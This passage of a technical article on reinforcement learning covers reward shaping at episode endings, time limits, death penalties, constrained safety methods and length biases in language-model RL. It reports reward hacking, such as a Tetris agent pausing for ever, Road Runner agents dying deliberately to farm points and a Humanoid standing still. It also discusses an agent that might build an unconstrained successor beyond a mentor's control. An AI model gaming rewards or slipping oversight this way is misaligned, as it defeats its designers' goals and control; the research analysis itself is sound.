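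The right condition took a while to find, and Grześ sets out three versions in his talk slides. The 1999 paper required a shaping reward of zero for moves out of the goal, which has no effect if the episode has already stopped. In his 2010 thesis, Grześ proposed a shaping reward of zero for the move into the goal. That also fails, because it still leaves a leftover term, now the potential of the state one step before the exit.

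For example, suppose the corridor square in front of the worthless exit has a potential of 1,000, the square in front of the other exit has a potential of 10, and the last move earns no shaping reward. The route to the worthless exit is worth 1000γ, all from entering its corridor. The other route is worth 110γ, with 10γ from entering its corridor and 100γ from the exit, so the route to the worthless exit has the higher return at every discount factor above zero. If the last moves are also shaped, with potentials of zero at the exits, they subtract 1,000 and 10 before discounting. The two routes are then worth 0 and 100γ, the same as without shaping.

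Without discounting, any constant potential is safe at the end of an episode, not just zero, as long as all endings share it. Klassen's row of squares can therefore have a potential of 9 at its only goal. With discounting, a shared constant favours some finishing times over others. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 10 at every ending adds about 9 to the return of a 10-step run and less than 4 to that of a 100-step run.

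The zero condition also applies when a constant c is added to every reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). Setting that potential to zero at the ending makes the shift safe by correcting the terminal value.

Proofs about shaping can still omit this problem. *PhysEDA* (2026), which describes a learning framework for designing electronic circuits, includes a proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof compares runs that start and finish in the same state, so the leftover term is the same for each. But a layout program has to choose between different finished layouts, and these need to have equal potentials, most simply zero.

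### What the repair costs

Suppose the only reward besides shaping is for reaching the goal. If the potential is zero at every ending, all runs that miss the goal have the same return, whether they stopped one step short or never left the start. The agent still earns shaping reward for steps towards the goal, but a penalty on the last step cancels it.

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, object to this and keep non-zero potentials at endings. They get the potentials by first solving a simplified version of the task, for example one that only tracks which room a robot is in. Then they train two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped rewards and chooses the actions. The other receives only the original rewards, and its policy is the one they keep. The first learner's policy may well be wrong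 for the original task, but that affects only exploration. Cipollone and colleagues prove that the second learner still finds the best policy, provided the algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose.

Early in training, the repair can also teach an agent to die. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on a small grid with a line of lava that had a single gap. Stepping into lava ends the episode with a reward of zero. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that it was −1 at the start. Since every ending has a potential of zero, an agent halfway to the goal gains about 0.5 in shaping reward by stepping into lava, while its best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

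Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards come to 1 for dying and 1 for reaching the goal, so lava is never the best choice. An agent that has barely started learning doesn't know that. These are the shares of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps, with ten runs for each figure:

| Shaping | Agent sees 7×7 squares | Agent sees 5×5 squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 19% |
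| Shortest path around obstacles | 29% | 43% |
| Straight-line distance | 53% | 58% |

Shaping by the shortest path was still worthwhile because those agents learned the task faster than unshaped ones, despite the extra deaths. Shaping by straight-line distance increased the deaths and gave no clear benefit. In a simulator, deaths during training only waste time, but for a robot that learns on real hardware, its behavior during the first 500,000 steps matters too.

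Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested the bicycle mistake, giving agents a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no deduction for moving away. The agents didn't learn the task in any of the 20 runs. On the lava grid, they died in only 8% of early episodes, but they were going round in loops.

### Recent ways around the condition

Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper suggests how to avoid rewarding the wrong ending. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the learner's estimates start at zero, potentials should lie between 0 and 1. The step into the goal then has a reward of 1 minus the last potential, which is still positive, and the step into any other ending has a negative reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials, from −1 to 0, were outside this range. They also tried adding 1 to the shortest-path potential, but only on a grid without lava, and to stop shaped runs from getting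 stuck in loops. Without the shift, 3 of 10 runs got stuck and never learned, and with it, 2 of 10 still failed. The shift also cancels most of the reward for reaching the goal. By their formula, the reward for finishing in 20 steps is about 0.94 before shaping, and shaping subtracts about 0.92 from it on the last step.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) builds both rules into its method. A small model that handles images and text compares pairs of pictures and judges which is closer to the goal, and a second model turns those judgements into potentials. The method sets the potential to zero at terminal states and caps it at 0.9 elsewhere, so the reward for reaching the goal is always at least 0.1. The zero condition makes it possible to use a small model, because the model's mistakes can slow learning but don't change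 which policy is best.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a looser condition, proving that the leftover term is harmless whenever its expected value doesn't depend on the agent's next action. One way to achieve this is to set the potential to zero at the end. Another is to give the agent any bonus, such as one for seeing something new, and subtract the accumulated total on the last step. Discounting makes that subtraction very large in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from 1,000 steps earlier takes a deduction of about 23,000.

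Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested this method and two others with similar guarantees on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. None outperformed an agent with an ordinary exploration bonus and no guarantee. Their own method did. It allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions, and adjusts the bonus only when it would otherwise make a worse action look best or one of the best actions look worse. The ideal version needs the true value of every action to identify these cases, but a real learner has only estimates.

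Reward functions written by language models usually lack the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards don't follow the potential formula, and warns that a bonus the agent can collect at every step may favour longer runs or later endings. A one-time bonus for a milestone can't accumulate this way, although it can still change which run scores best. *PGPO* (2026) applies the formula to language-model agents that work over many turns, but uses it to decide which turns deserve credit for the result.

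### Endings and time limits

Training episodes often stop for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. For example, a program may reset a simulated robot after 1,000 steps even though the robot could walk for hours. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two situations. If the limit is part of the task, as in a timed match, the agent needs to know how much time is left. If the limit is only meant to give the agent more varied practice, it shouldn't influence the agent's choices.

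For the second situation they give a simple rule. After a step with reward r into state s′, the learner moves its estimate for the previous state towards

- r, if the task really ended
- r + γv(s′), in every other case, including when time ran out.

Here v(s′) is the learner's estimate of what s′ is worth. Using such an estimate in place of rewards the learner hasn't seen is called *bootstrapping*. Pronovost and colleagues use the same rule to handle emergency stops, where a person rather than a time limit ends the episode.

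If a robot earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99 and could go on forever, its state is worth 100. But if the code treats running out of time as an ending, the last step of each episode trains the learner to value the same state at 1. The learner can't tell the two cases apart, so its estimate settles between 1 and 100.

Pardo and colleagues built a grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, standing still gave 0, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that couldn't observe the time remaining, and whose code treated timeouts as endings, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent that could observe the time remaining went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stood still. The agent that bootstrapped at timeouts headed for the most rewarding goal, which is the best policy when there is no real time limit.

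A deadline can also make a harmful action the best choice. In another of their examples, the agent can wait, which earns 0, or jump into a trap. The jump earns a reward of 1, and each later step in the trap gives a reward of -1. With a fixed time limit, the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, because the episode ends before any penalties. An agent that can't observe how much time is left can't learn this plan, and does best never to jump.

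Something similar happened with Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. In 300-step episodes, an agent that could see the remaining time hopped normally, then threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. An agent that bootstrapped at timeouts trained on episodes of only 200 steps, yet learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

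Confusing the two kinds of ending also interferes with *experience replay*, in which an agent stores past steps and retrains on them. In a maze-like grid with a reward of −1 per step, treating a timeout as an ending makes the square where it happened look as good as a square next to the goal. Timeouts happen in different places as the agent improves, but the old ones stay in the store. Earlier research had found that learning on this grid got much worse with a larger store. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the problem and nearly eliminated it by bootstrapping at timeouts.

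Part of the trouble was in the tools. Gym, the standard collection of test tasks at the time, came with a time limit that by default reported running out of time as an ordinary ending, and Pardo and colleagues had to remove it for their experiments. Gymnasium, its successor, returns two separate signals after every step: `terminated` for a true ending and `truncated` for a run that something outside the task cut short. Pardo and colleagues themselves recommend Tonic, a library with support for both of their methods. The signals only help if the training code uses them, and a program that merges them into a single "done" brings the old problem back. (Length limits on a language model's answers raise the same issue.)

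Time limits complicate the zero-potential condition too. Grześ, and Müller and Kudenko after him, apply it to any state where an episode stops, including one where time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at lava and at the goal but keep the usual potential at the time limit. Each choice is right for a different kind of learner. If the code counts a timeout as an ending worth zero, nothing cancels the last potential, so it has to be zero. If the code bootstraps, the learner's estimate for the last state in the shaped task is V(s′) − Φ(s′), where V is its value in the original task, and the learner aims for

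r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s).

When code bootstraps at a time limit, the last potential already cancels. Code that also sets the potential to zero removes it a second time, which adds −γΦ(s′) to the final step. On the lava grid, an agent that ran out of time at the starting square, where the potential is −1, would receive a bonus of 0.99, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

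## Penalties for dying: how large they must be and what they reward

Designers often subtract a penalty D from the return when the agent reaches a bad ending, to discourage avoidable deaths. If the objective is discounted, the penalty also rewards the agent for delaying a death it can't avoid.

### What a step of delay is worth

Suppose an agent can die now, or go through one more step with a reward of r and die after that. Dying now is worth −D and waiting is worth r − γD. Waiting is better when

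r > −D(1 − γ).

Delaying death by one step is therefore worth D(1 − γ), and the agent will accept a penalty of up to that amount per step. With D = 100 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1, so the agent accepts a reward of −0.9 but not −1.1. The comparison is the same at every step, so an agent that accepts −0.9 once will accept it for as long as it can stay alive.

These are the limits for other penalties and discount factors:

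| Death penalty | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Agents that care more about the future accept less suffering to postpone a penalty, because a penalty one step away counts almost as much to them as a penalty now.

Discounting has the opposite effect on distant deaths. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that is 500 steps away counts for only 0.66. If all other rewards are zero, the agent will accept certain death in 500 steps in exchange for a reward of 1 now. When the 500 steps are nearly over, it will accept a reward of almost −1 per step to delay that death.

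*Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moazami and Doerschuk, 2020) describes an agent that learns only from a discounted death signal. A state k steps before the end of a failed run gets a danger score of γᵏ, or zero if k is above a fixed limit. The agent predicts where each action leads and picks the least dangerous result. It learned to balance a pole on a cart in far fewer steps than standard methods, but staying alive is the whole goal of that task.

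Without discounting, a run that ends in death after n steps has a return of r₁ + … + rₙ − D, where D is the penalty for dying. If every policy leads to death sooner or later, the penalty lowers every return by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best. With a reward of −0.9 per step, the best policy is to die as soon as possible, whether D is 100 or a million.

This holds only if death is certain. When the agent can escape death, a policy that dies with probability q loses qD on average, so the penalty favours safer policies. A time limit can also restore the incentive to delay, because an agent that survives until the limit never receives the penalty.

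Discounting makes an agent delay a penalty but hurry towards a reward for a good ending. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an agent that has to reach a safe region. Without discounting, the best policy only has to make sure that the agent arrives eventually, but with discounting it has to get the agent there in the fewest possible steps.

A designer could keep the discounting and remove the incentive to stall by making the penalty grow by a factor of 1/γ per step. But in a long episode, the penalty would become enormous, like the deduction that cancels an old bonus in reward shaping.

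### The smallest penalty that works

If the penalty is too small, the agent may still die on purpose because dying gives a higher return than continuing. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) ask how large the penalty must be for the best policy to minimise the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever the other rewards are. They study undiscounted tasks in which every sensible policy eventually reaches either a safe goal or an unsafe state. They also assume that the return of a policy that never finishes falls without limit, so the best policy cannot be to avoid death by waiting for ever.

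Their formula is

penalty = (R_max − R_min) × diameter / controllability.

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. The *diameter* measures how long a run can last: it is the highest expected number of steps to an ending, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The *controllability* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, one finds the state where their chances differ most, and the controllability is the smallest of these differences. (Taken literally, this gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so only pairs that differ in risk should count.)

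The formula comes from comparing a risky policy with a safer one. The safer policy reduces the probability of death by at least the controllability C, which lowers the expected penalty by at least C times the full penalty. The risky policy can gain at most R_max − R_min per step in ordinary rewards, for a number of steps no greater than the diameter. The safer policy is therefore certain to be better if C times the penalty is greater than (R_max − R_min) times the diameter.

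The paper's example has four states. From the start, one action leads to an unsafe state and the other to a midpoint, one step before the goal. Every ordinary move gives a reward of −1, so reaching the goal gives a total reward of −2, and the agent will choose to die unless the penalty for dying is more than 2. The formula gives the same threshold for a reward range of 1, a diameter of 2 and a controllability of 1.

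If each action at the start has the other's effect with probability p, and the agent gets stuck at the midpoint with probability p on each step, then at p = 0.25 the controllability falls to 0.5 and the formula gives a penalty of 4. But comparing the two policies' returns directly shows that about 2.33 is enough. The formula is therefore sufficient but not exact, although the 2023 paper claims to prove that any smaller penalty is unsafe. The paper's own tests also contradict that claim, because a penalty that left out the diameter still produced safe policies when p was close to 0.5. A later version of *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) gives only a lower and an upper bound for the smallest safe penalty, and shows that computing it accurately is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method.

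In their practical algorithm, the agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as its penalty, instead of using the formula. This amounts to assuming a controllability of 1. If the agent keeps ending up in unsafe states by accident, its lowest estimate falls and the penalty grows. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present this rule as the entire method and point out that it adds no settings to tune.

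In their 2023 experiments, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid with lava. The agent got +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. With small penalties, the agent learned to enter the lava to end its runs early, and with large ones it took longer to learn. The learned penalty was a good compromise, and it grew when they made random actions more frequent.

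They also tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, where a collision ended the run with a reward of −1. With an ordinary learning algorithm, the robot learned to make short, risky runs that earned high returns but often ended in a crash. The learned penalty greatly reduced crashes but also lowered returns.

Some of that loss is unavoidable, because an agent whose penalty is above the threshold takes any detour that lowers its risk at all, like the agent in the 4×3 grid that walks into a wall to keep away from the bad exit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are very risk-averse and that the method treats all unsafe endings as equally bad, whether the robot breaks a vase or hits a baby.

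### Deaths that come long after the mistake

When rewards are discounted, the required penalty also depends on how many steps pass before death. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes unsafe states absorbing, with a reward of −C at every step, and examines how large C must be for safe actions to have higher value than unsafe ones.

Suppose an action makes death certain H steps later. At best, the agent earns r_max on each step until then and −C for ever after. A safe action is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action therefore always wins if

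C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

When ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the equivalent one-off penalty, C/(1 − γ), has to be about 11 if death comes 10 steps after the mistake, 173 if it comes 100 steps after, and 15,100 if it comes 500 steps after.

This creates a conflict. A penalty of 15,100 prevents a mistake whose consequences are 500 steps away. But if the agent makes the mistake anyway, or if something else makes its death certain, each step of delay is now worth 151. The penalty has to be that large because discounting shrinks it over 500 steps, and near the end of the run there is no longer any shrinkage to make up for. (Designers of treatment policies for dying patients face the same conflict.)

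### Why a large enough penalty can still fail

These thresholds all describe the best policy, which a learning agent may not find or keep to. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested penalties larger than the best return the agent could earn. In the video game Pong, they treated moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe, with a penalty that exceeded the best possible return by 46. The agent learned to avoid the area most of the time but never stopped entering it.

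The cause was forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops seeing examples of it, and further training can overwrite what it learned. After one agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30%. The agent attempted catastrophes in about 1.2% of episodes while it was learning and 0.3% after Saunders and colleagues switched learning off. When they also made it always choose its most probable action, it attempted none.

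### Limiting the probability of death

A designer can limit the probability of death, for example to 1%, rather than penalize death, and have the agent maximize its return within that limit. The designer then doesn't have to express a death in units of reward, and rescaling the rewards doesn't change the limit.

If the agent's current risk of death is 0.9%, it will accept another 0.1% for any gain, however small, because the limit allows it, but no gain will persuade it to go to 1.1%. An undiscounted agent with a death penalty of 100 instead accepts an extra 0.1% risk only when it gains more than 0.1 in reward, and it has no upper limit on its total risk.

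A limit on the probability of dying at some point during a run doesn't reward an agent for delaying death. But the limit doesn't help when death is certain, because no policy can satisfy it.

Many algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty. They subtract λ times the probability of death from the return, raising λ while the agent is over the limit and lowering it while the agent is under. The agent then learns under a death penalty of λ, a size chosen by the algorithm. If the algorithm discounts deaths in the same way as rewards, the agent again has an incentive to delay death. If the limit is zero and some risk is unavoidable, λ keeps rising.

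Limits have also been hard to enforce. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran two standard constrained algorithms on their obstacle task with the limit at zero, and the agents trained with each still crashed often. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, identify one reason, similar to the forgetting in Pong. As a policy becomes safer, it breaks the rules less often, so the agent has fewer examples to learn from about where danger begins and becomes less safe. More recent methods do better on small tasks. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026), two earlier methods had a high probability of entering unsafe states in a grid task and a driving task, while the new method, which also learns which emergency action to take, had a probability of exactly zero.

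Another option is to enforce the limit from outside the agent. In their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues had a person watch the agent for about four hours and replace every catastrophic action with a safe one. A second program learned to imitate the person and then took over permanently. It blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, including attempts by a Pong agent trained to seek catastrophes. But the method needs many examples of attempted catastrophes. If the Pong agent had been careful from the start, collecting enough of them would have taken an estimated 110 days.

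### Agents that paused, died and stood still

The best-known case of an agent avoiding an ending involved no death penalty. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games by reading the console's memory. It first uses a short recording of a person playing to find numbers in memory that tend to go up, such as the score or the level. Then it tries many sequences of button presses and keeps those that make these numbers rise.

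The program was terrible at Tetris and never completed a line. Placing a piece earns a few points, which may have encouraged it to drop pieces quickly instead of packing them well. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

Murphy's account of another game, Bubble Bobble, suggests why. Some of the numbers that the program had learned to increase were counters, such as the current position in the music, which keep rising during a pause. A paused game therefore looks like modest progress. Pausing was even useful in Bubble Bobble, where the program paused for about a thousand frames while it generated new plans at random, found a good one, unpaused and killed three monsters in quick succession. In Tetris there was no good plan left to find. The incentive is survival bias, because a small reward for continuing was enough to make ending the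 game the worse choice.

Road Runner shows the opposite failure. The player runs from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. The agent's reward is the score, and losing a life doesn't reduce it. Saunders and colleagues describe how agents learn to die at a precise moment near the end of the first level, which makes them repeat part of it. The agents earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) had already listed Road Runner among the games with a "score exploit", a way to get a high score without achieving the game's stated aim.

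This is termination bias, although the "death" is not a terminal state. The game goes on, so the death is worth whatever the agent will earn in the replay. The agent also undervalues the second level, since a better player would score more by moving on.

The exploit was difficult to remove. An early version of the blocking program stopped the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the corner and waited there for the coyote, in a position that looked unlike anything in the program's training data. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the program, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A death penalty 15,000 points larger than the best return didn't end the deaths either. The agent still got stuck at random times with a policy that killed it quickly.

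Simulated walkers get an explicit reward for staying alive. In the standard version of Humanoid, a two-legged figure gets 5 points for every step it stays upright, plus a reward for moving forward. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that the figure can collect nearly 5,000 points by standing still for 1,000 steps, and slightly more by falling forward at the end. Researchers had taken scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as signs that an algorithm had solved the task, but the paper argues that neither score is much evidence of walking.

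A fall forfeits the remaining bonus, so the bonus works like a death penalty that starts at 5,000 and shrinks by 5 with each step. An agent has to fall many times while learning to walk, and each fall loses so much reward that the paper's algorithm settled on standing still. Walking earns more, so standing still isn't the best policy under these rewards, unlike the Tetris program's pause. The survival bias here discourages exploration. The paper removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final evaluation. It suggests that the bonus was originally meant to help agents that choose their actions partly at random, and so can't stand still anyway.

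### Very large and infinite penalties

Even if death matters more than anything else, giving it an infinite penalty leaves an agent in the real world with no basis for choosing between actions. Every real-world action has a non-zero probability of death, so crossing the road at a green light and crossing a motorway blindfolded both have an expected value of minus infinity.

A designer can avoid this by comparing probabilities of death first and using the return only to break ties. But exact ties are rare, so the agent would give up any reward to reduce its risk by one part in a trillion. A very large finite penalty has nearly the same effect. With a penalty of a billion, a risk difference of one in a hundred million is worth 10 units of reward. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so estimation errors would determine most of the agent's choices.

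Large penalties can also be hard to learn from. One of the algorithms that Saunders and colleagues used reduces every reward to +1 or −1 to keep training stable, so no penalty can exceed the rest of the return.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use this sensitivity to tiny risks as a safety mechanism. Their agent is a variant of AIXI. Its real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but it believes that a reward of −L is also possible, where L is very large. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it can gain little from trying anything new and believes it would risk a very large loss.

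On their scale, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1. If the agent thinks there is a probability q of getting −L for ever, its expected value is at most

(1 − q) − qL = 1 − (L + 1)q.

Whenever the value falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a trusted *mentor*, which can be a person or another program. This is sure to happen once the probability q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 0.2% when L = 999 and two in a million when L = 999,999.

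New events trigger the handover because some environments the agent considers possible behave normally until a particular event first happens, then give −L from then on. The agent's experience so far can't rule them out. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short program could recognize unless a mentor has caused it first. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required, so an event with a 100-bit description needs an L of at least 10³⁰.

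Ebtekar and Cohen mention a version in which designers set the value of death to −L instead of the usual 0. In this theory, as in Martin and colleagues' work, death is represented as missing probability. Ordinary rewards could stay between 0 and 1, and Ebtekar and Cohen expect the agent to behave in much the same way. The agent would hand over control whenever it thought it might be about to die.

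The penalty doesn't paralyse this agent because it can always defer to a mentor. The mentors have to be safe, however, and the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. It may never achieve a valuable result that is beyond every mentor's ability. The theoretical agent also can't be computed, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave it to future experiments to test whether any value of L makes a practical system both safe and useful. They add that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

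### Fates worse than death

Some outcomes, such as endless suffering, may be worse than death. An objective that captured everything people care about would have to rank them below death. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, argues that an early, very powerful AI shouldn't have such an objective. The entry uses *hyperexistential risk* to mean the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone.

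Suppose designers wrote a function V that scores every outcome by what people truly value. A single flipped bit could reverse the sign, and a system built to maximize V would then maximize −V, pursuing whatever V ranks lowest. A blackmailer could also use V to find the most effective threat.

The effect of reversing an objective's sign depends on whether death ranks above or below endless suffering. If the objective values endless suffering at −100 and death at 0, the reversed system seeks endless suffering. If death is worth −200 instead, the reversed system seeks death. So a penalty for death that makes a system prolong suffering would also make this error lead to death rather than something worse.

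One possible safeguard against a reversed sign is a decoy, a harmless event that the objective ranks below everything else, such as a certain string being written on paper. A system with a reversed sign would then fill the universe with pieces of paper. Arbital rejects this idea because a capable AI would notice that the event is only likely to happen because its own objective mentions it, and would therefore leave the decoy out of any successor it built. Using an event that already happens occasionally might avoid this problem, but the designers would have to give it a weight small enough that the AI didn't spend all its effort preventing it.

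Arbital's preferred repair is to leave the information out. An early system should have a limited task, avoid all side effects that its operators haven't approved, and contain no full account of human values. If people label examples for it to learn from, they should give death and anything worse the same "bad" label. Reversing the sign would then still be disastrous, but it wouldn't direct the system towards the worst outcomes in particular. Arbital considers this worth doing because the very worst outcomes are a small fraction of those possible, so only a system that can identify them is likely to bring them about, whereas almost any powerful system could kill everyone if its safeguards failed.

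The large negative reward in Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is probably less dangerous in this respect, because it applies to anything new and doesn't describe what people would find unbearable.

Two readers object to the entry in comments. One argues that a system with a single label for death and everything worse would be indifferent among those outcomes, even between human extinction and endless suffering. If a severely ill person begged to die, it would refuse, because there is always some chance that the person will enjoy life again. The same reader argues that an AI with the full set of values might delete the worst outcomes from its own objective to protect itself from blackmail, and would then have the same indifference.

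The other objection is that nobody can learn what people value without also learning what they don't. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, a system has to compare that with being in pain. Arbital's entry only partly answers this objection. Using one label moves a system further from the danger, but according to the entry, some errors might still lead back to the full ranking.

How much these objections matter depends on the system's job. An AI with a narrow engineering task may never have to choose between death and something worse, so being unable to tell them apart does little harm. A system that advises on the care of dying patients would face that choice routinely.

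## Stopping, cut-off and length in language-model training

When a language model learns by reinforcement learning, an episode is usually a single response. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and each action adds one *token*, which is a word or part of a word. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the episode as ending when the model produces a special stop token or uses up its length budget. The model can also give up by writing "I don't know" and then stopping, and each of these endings needs a score.

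*Back to Basics* (2024) describes the usual setup for training on human preferences. The discount factor is 1, so a model gains nothing just by postponing a bad score. The main reward comes at the stop token from a *reward model*, a program that predicts how much people would like the response. Every token also carries a small penalty for drifting from the original model. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that these penalties add up over a long response, creating a mild termination bias. Adding a reward for length offset this bias and led to longer and better reasoning.

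*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) reports the opposite bias. One version of its reward was zero or positive for almost every token and included no special reward for the stop token, so the model learned to ramble. Assigning the whole reward to the stop token solved the problem.

### A fixed score for never stopping

A reward model learns to score a response at its stop token, so its score for a response without one means very little. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts, describes an early remedy called the "EOS trick" (end of sequence). Any response that reaches the length limit without a stop token gets a fixed score of −1. According to the paper, the trick is useful because it gives every response a defined score and the model an incentive to be brief.

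A score of −1 punishes a model for not stopping only if the model would score higher by stopping. In that project, human-written summaries scored 0 on average. In one example, a summary that ended properly scored −3.4, so a model that could do no better would score higher by never stopping. After reinforcement learning, the model's summary of the same post scored 2.9, and stopping was clearly the better choice. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a score of about −10 instead, so running on is much less likely to score higher than a poor answer that ends properly.

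### Cut-off answers in DAPO

Length limits matter more for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trains a model on mathematics problems with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. It builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm in which the model writes several responses to each question. *DAPO* uses 16. Training makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

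The team's training code originally punished every response that hit the length limit. This made the training signal noisy, because the reasoning in those responses may have been sound. When the team left cut-off responses out of the update, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%.

Leaving a response out still gives it a value. In GRPO, a response with exactly the average reward has no direct effect on the update, so excluding a cut-off response amounts to giving it the average. Running out of room is then better than a wrong answer and worse than a right one. On a question that the model usually gets wrong, it has little reason to finish. (GRPO keeps no estimate of what an unfinished response is worth, so it can't bootstrap at the limit as Pardo and colleagues do.)

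The full recipe therefore adds a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit. For a response of L tokens, it adds

- 0, if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L)/4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if L is above 20,480.

At 18,432 tokens the length penalty is −0.5, so a correct answer gets 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. At 20,480 tokens a correct answer gets 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. Past 16,384 tokens, each additional 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.24. Because a correct answer gets 2 more than a wrong one of the same length, thinking for another 1,000 tokens raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than about 12 percentage points.

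Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% with this penalty. The team added its changes one after another, so the gain from each may depend on the order. The AIME has only 30 problems, so three percentage points is about one problem, although the team averaged accuracy over 32 attempts at the whole set.

### Dividing the penalty by length

Liu and colleagues traced another of GRPO's effects on length to a division in its formula. GRPO scores each response relative to its group, divides that score by the response's length, and applies the result to every token. If two wrong answers to the same question both score −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the short answer gets −0.01 and each token of the long one gets −0.001.

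Suppose that two wrong answers share their first 99 tokens, after which the model stops in one and keeps writing in the other. The update discourages stopping ten times as strongly as continuing, so on average the model becomes more likely to continue. For correct answers, the bias favors stopping, because each token of a short correct answer gets more encouragement than each token of a long one.

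The two wrong answers have the same return, so the objective itself doesn't favour either. The bias comes entirely from the learning rule, and dividing by a number that is the same for both answers removes it. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. Liu and colleagues divide by a constant, such as the length budget, and call their version Dr. GRPO. If the group's responses add up to 10,000 tokens and the budget is 3,000, the scores per token are:

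| Method | Each token of the 100-token answer | Each token of the 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1/100 | −1/1,000 |
| DAPO | −1/10,000 | −1/10,000 |
| Dr. GRPO | −1/3,000 | −1/3,000 |

The size of these numbers matters little, because designers can adjust the learning rate to compensate. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the spread of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

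Liu and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on school competition mathematics. Under GRPO, its responses kept getting longer even after its rewards had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on the test problems without hurting accuracy. The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, also grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers saw this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may account for some of the growth, though experiments on small models can't show how much.

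They found the same division in all five open-source versions of PPO they checked, even though the formula for PPO, an older algorithm, doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every chunk of text has the same length.

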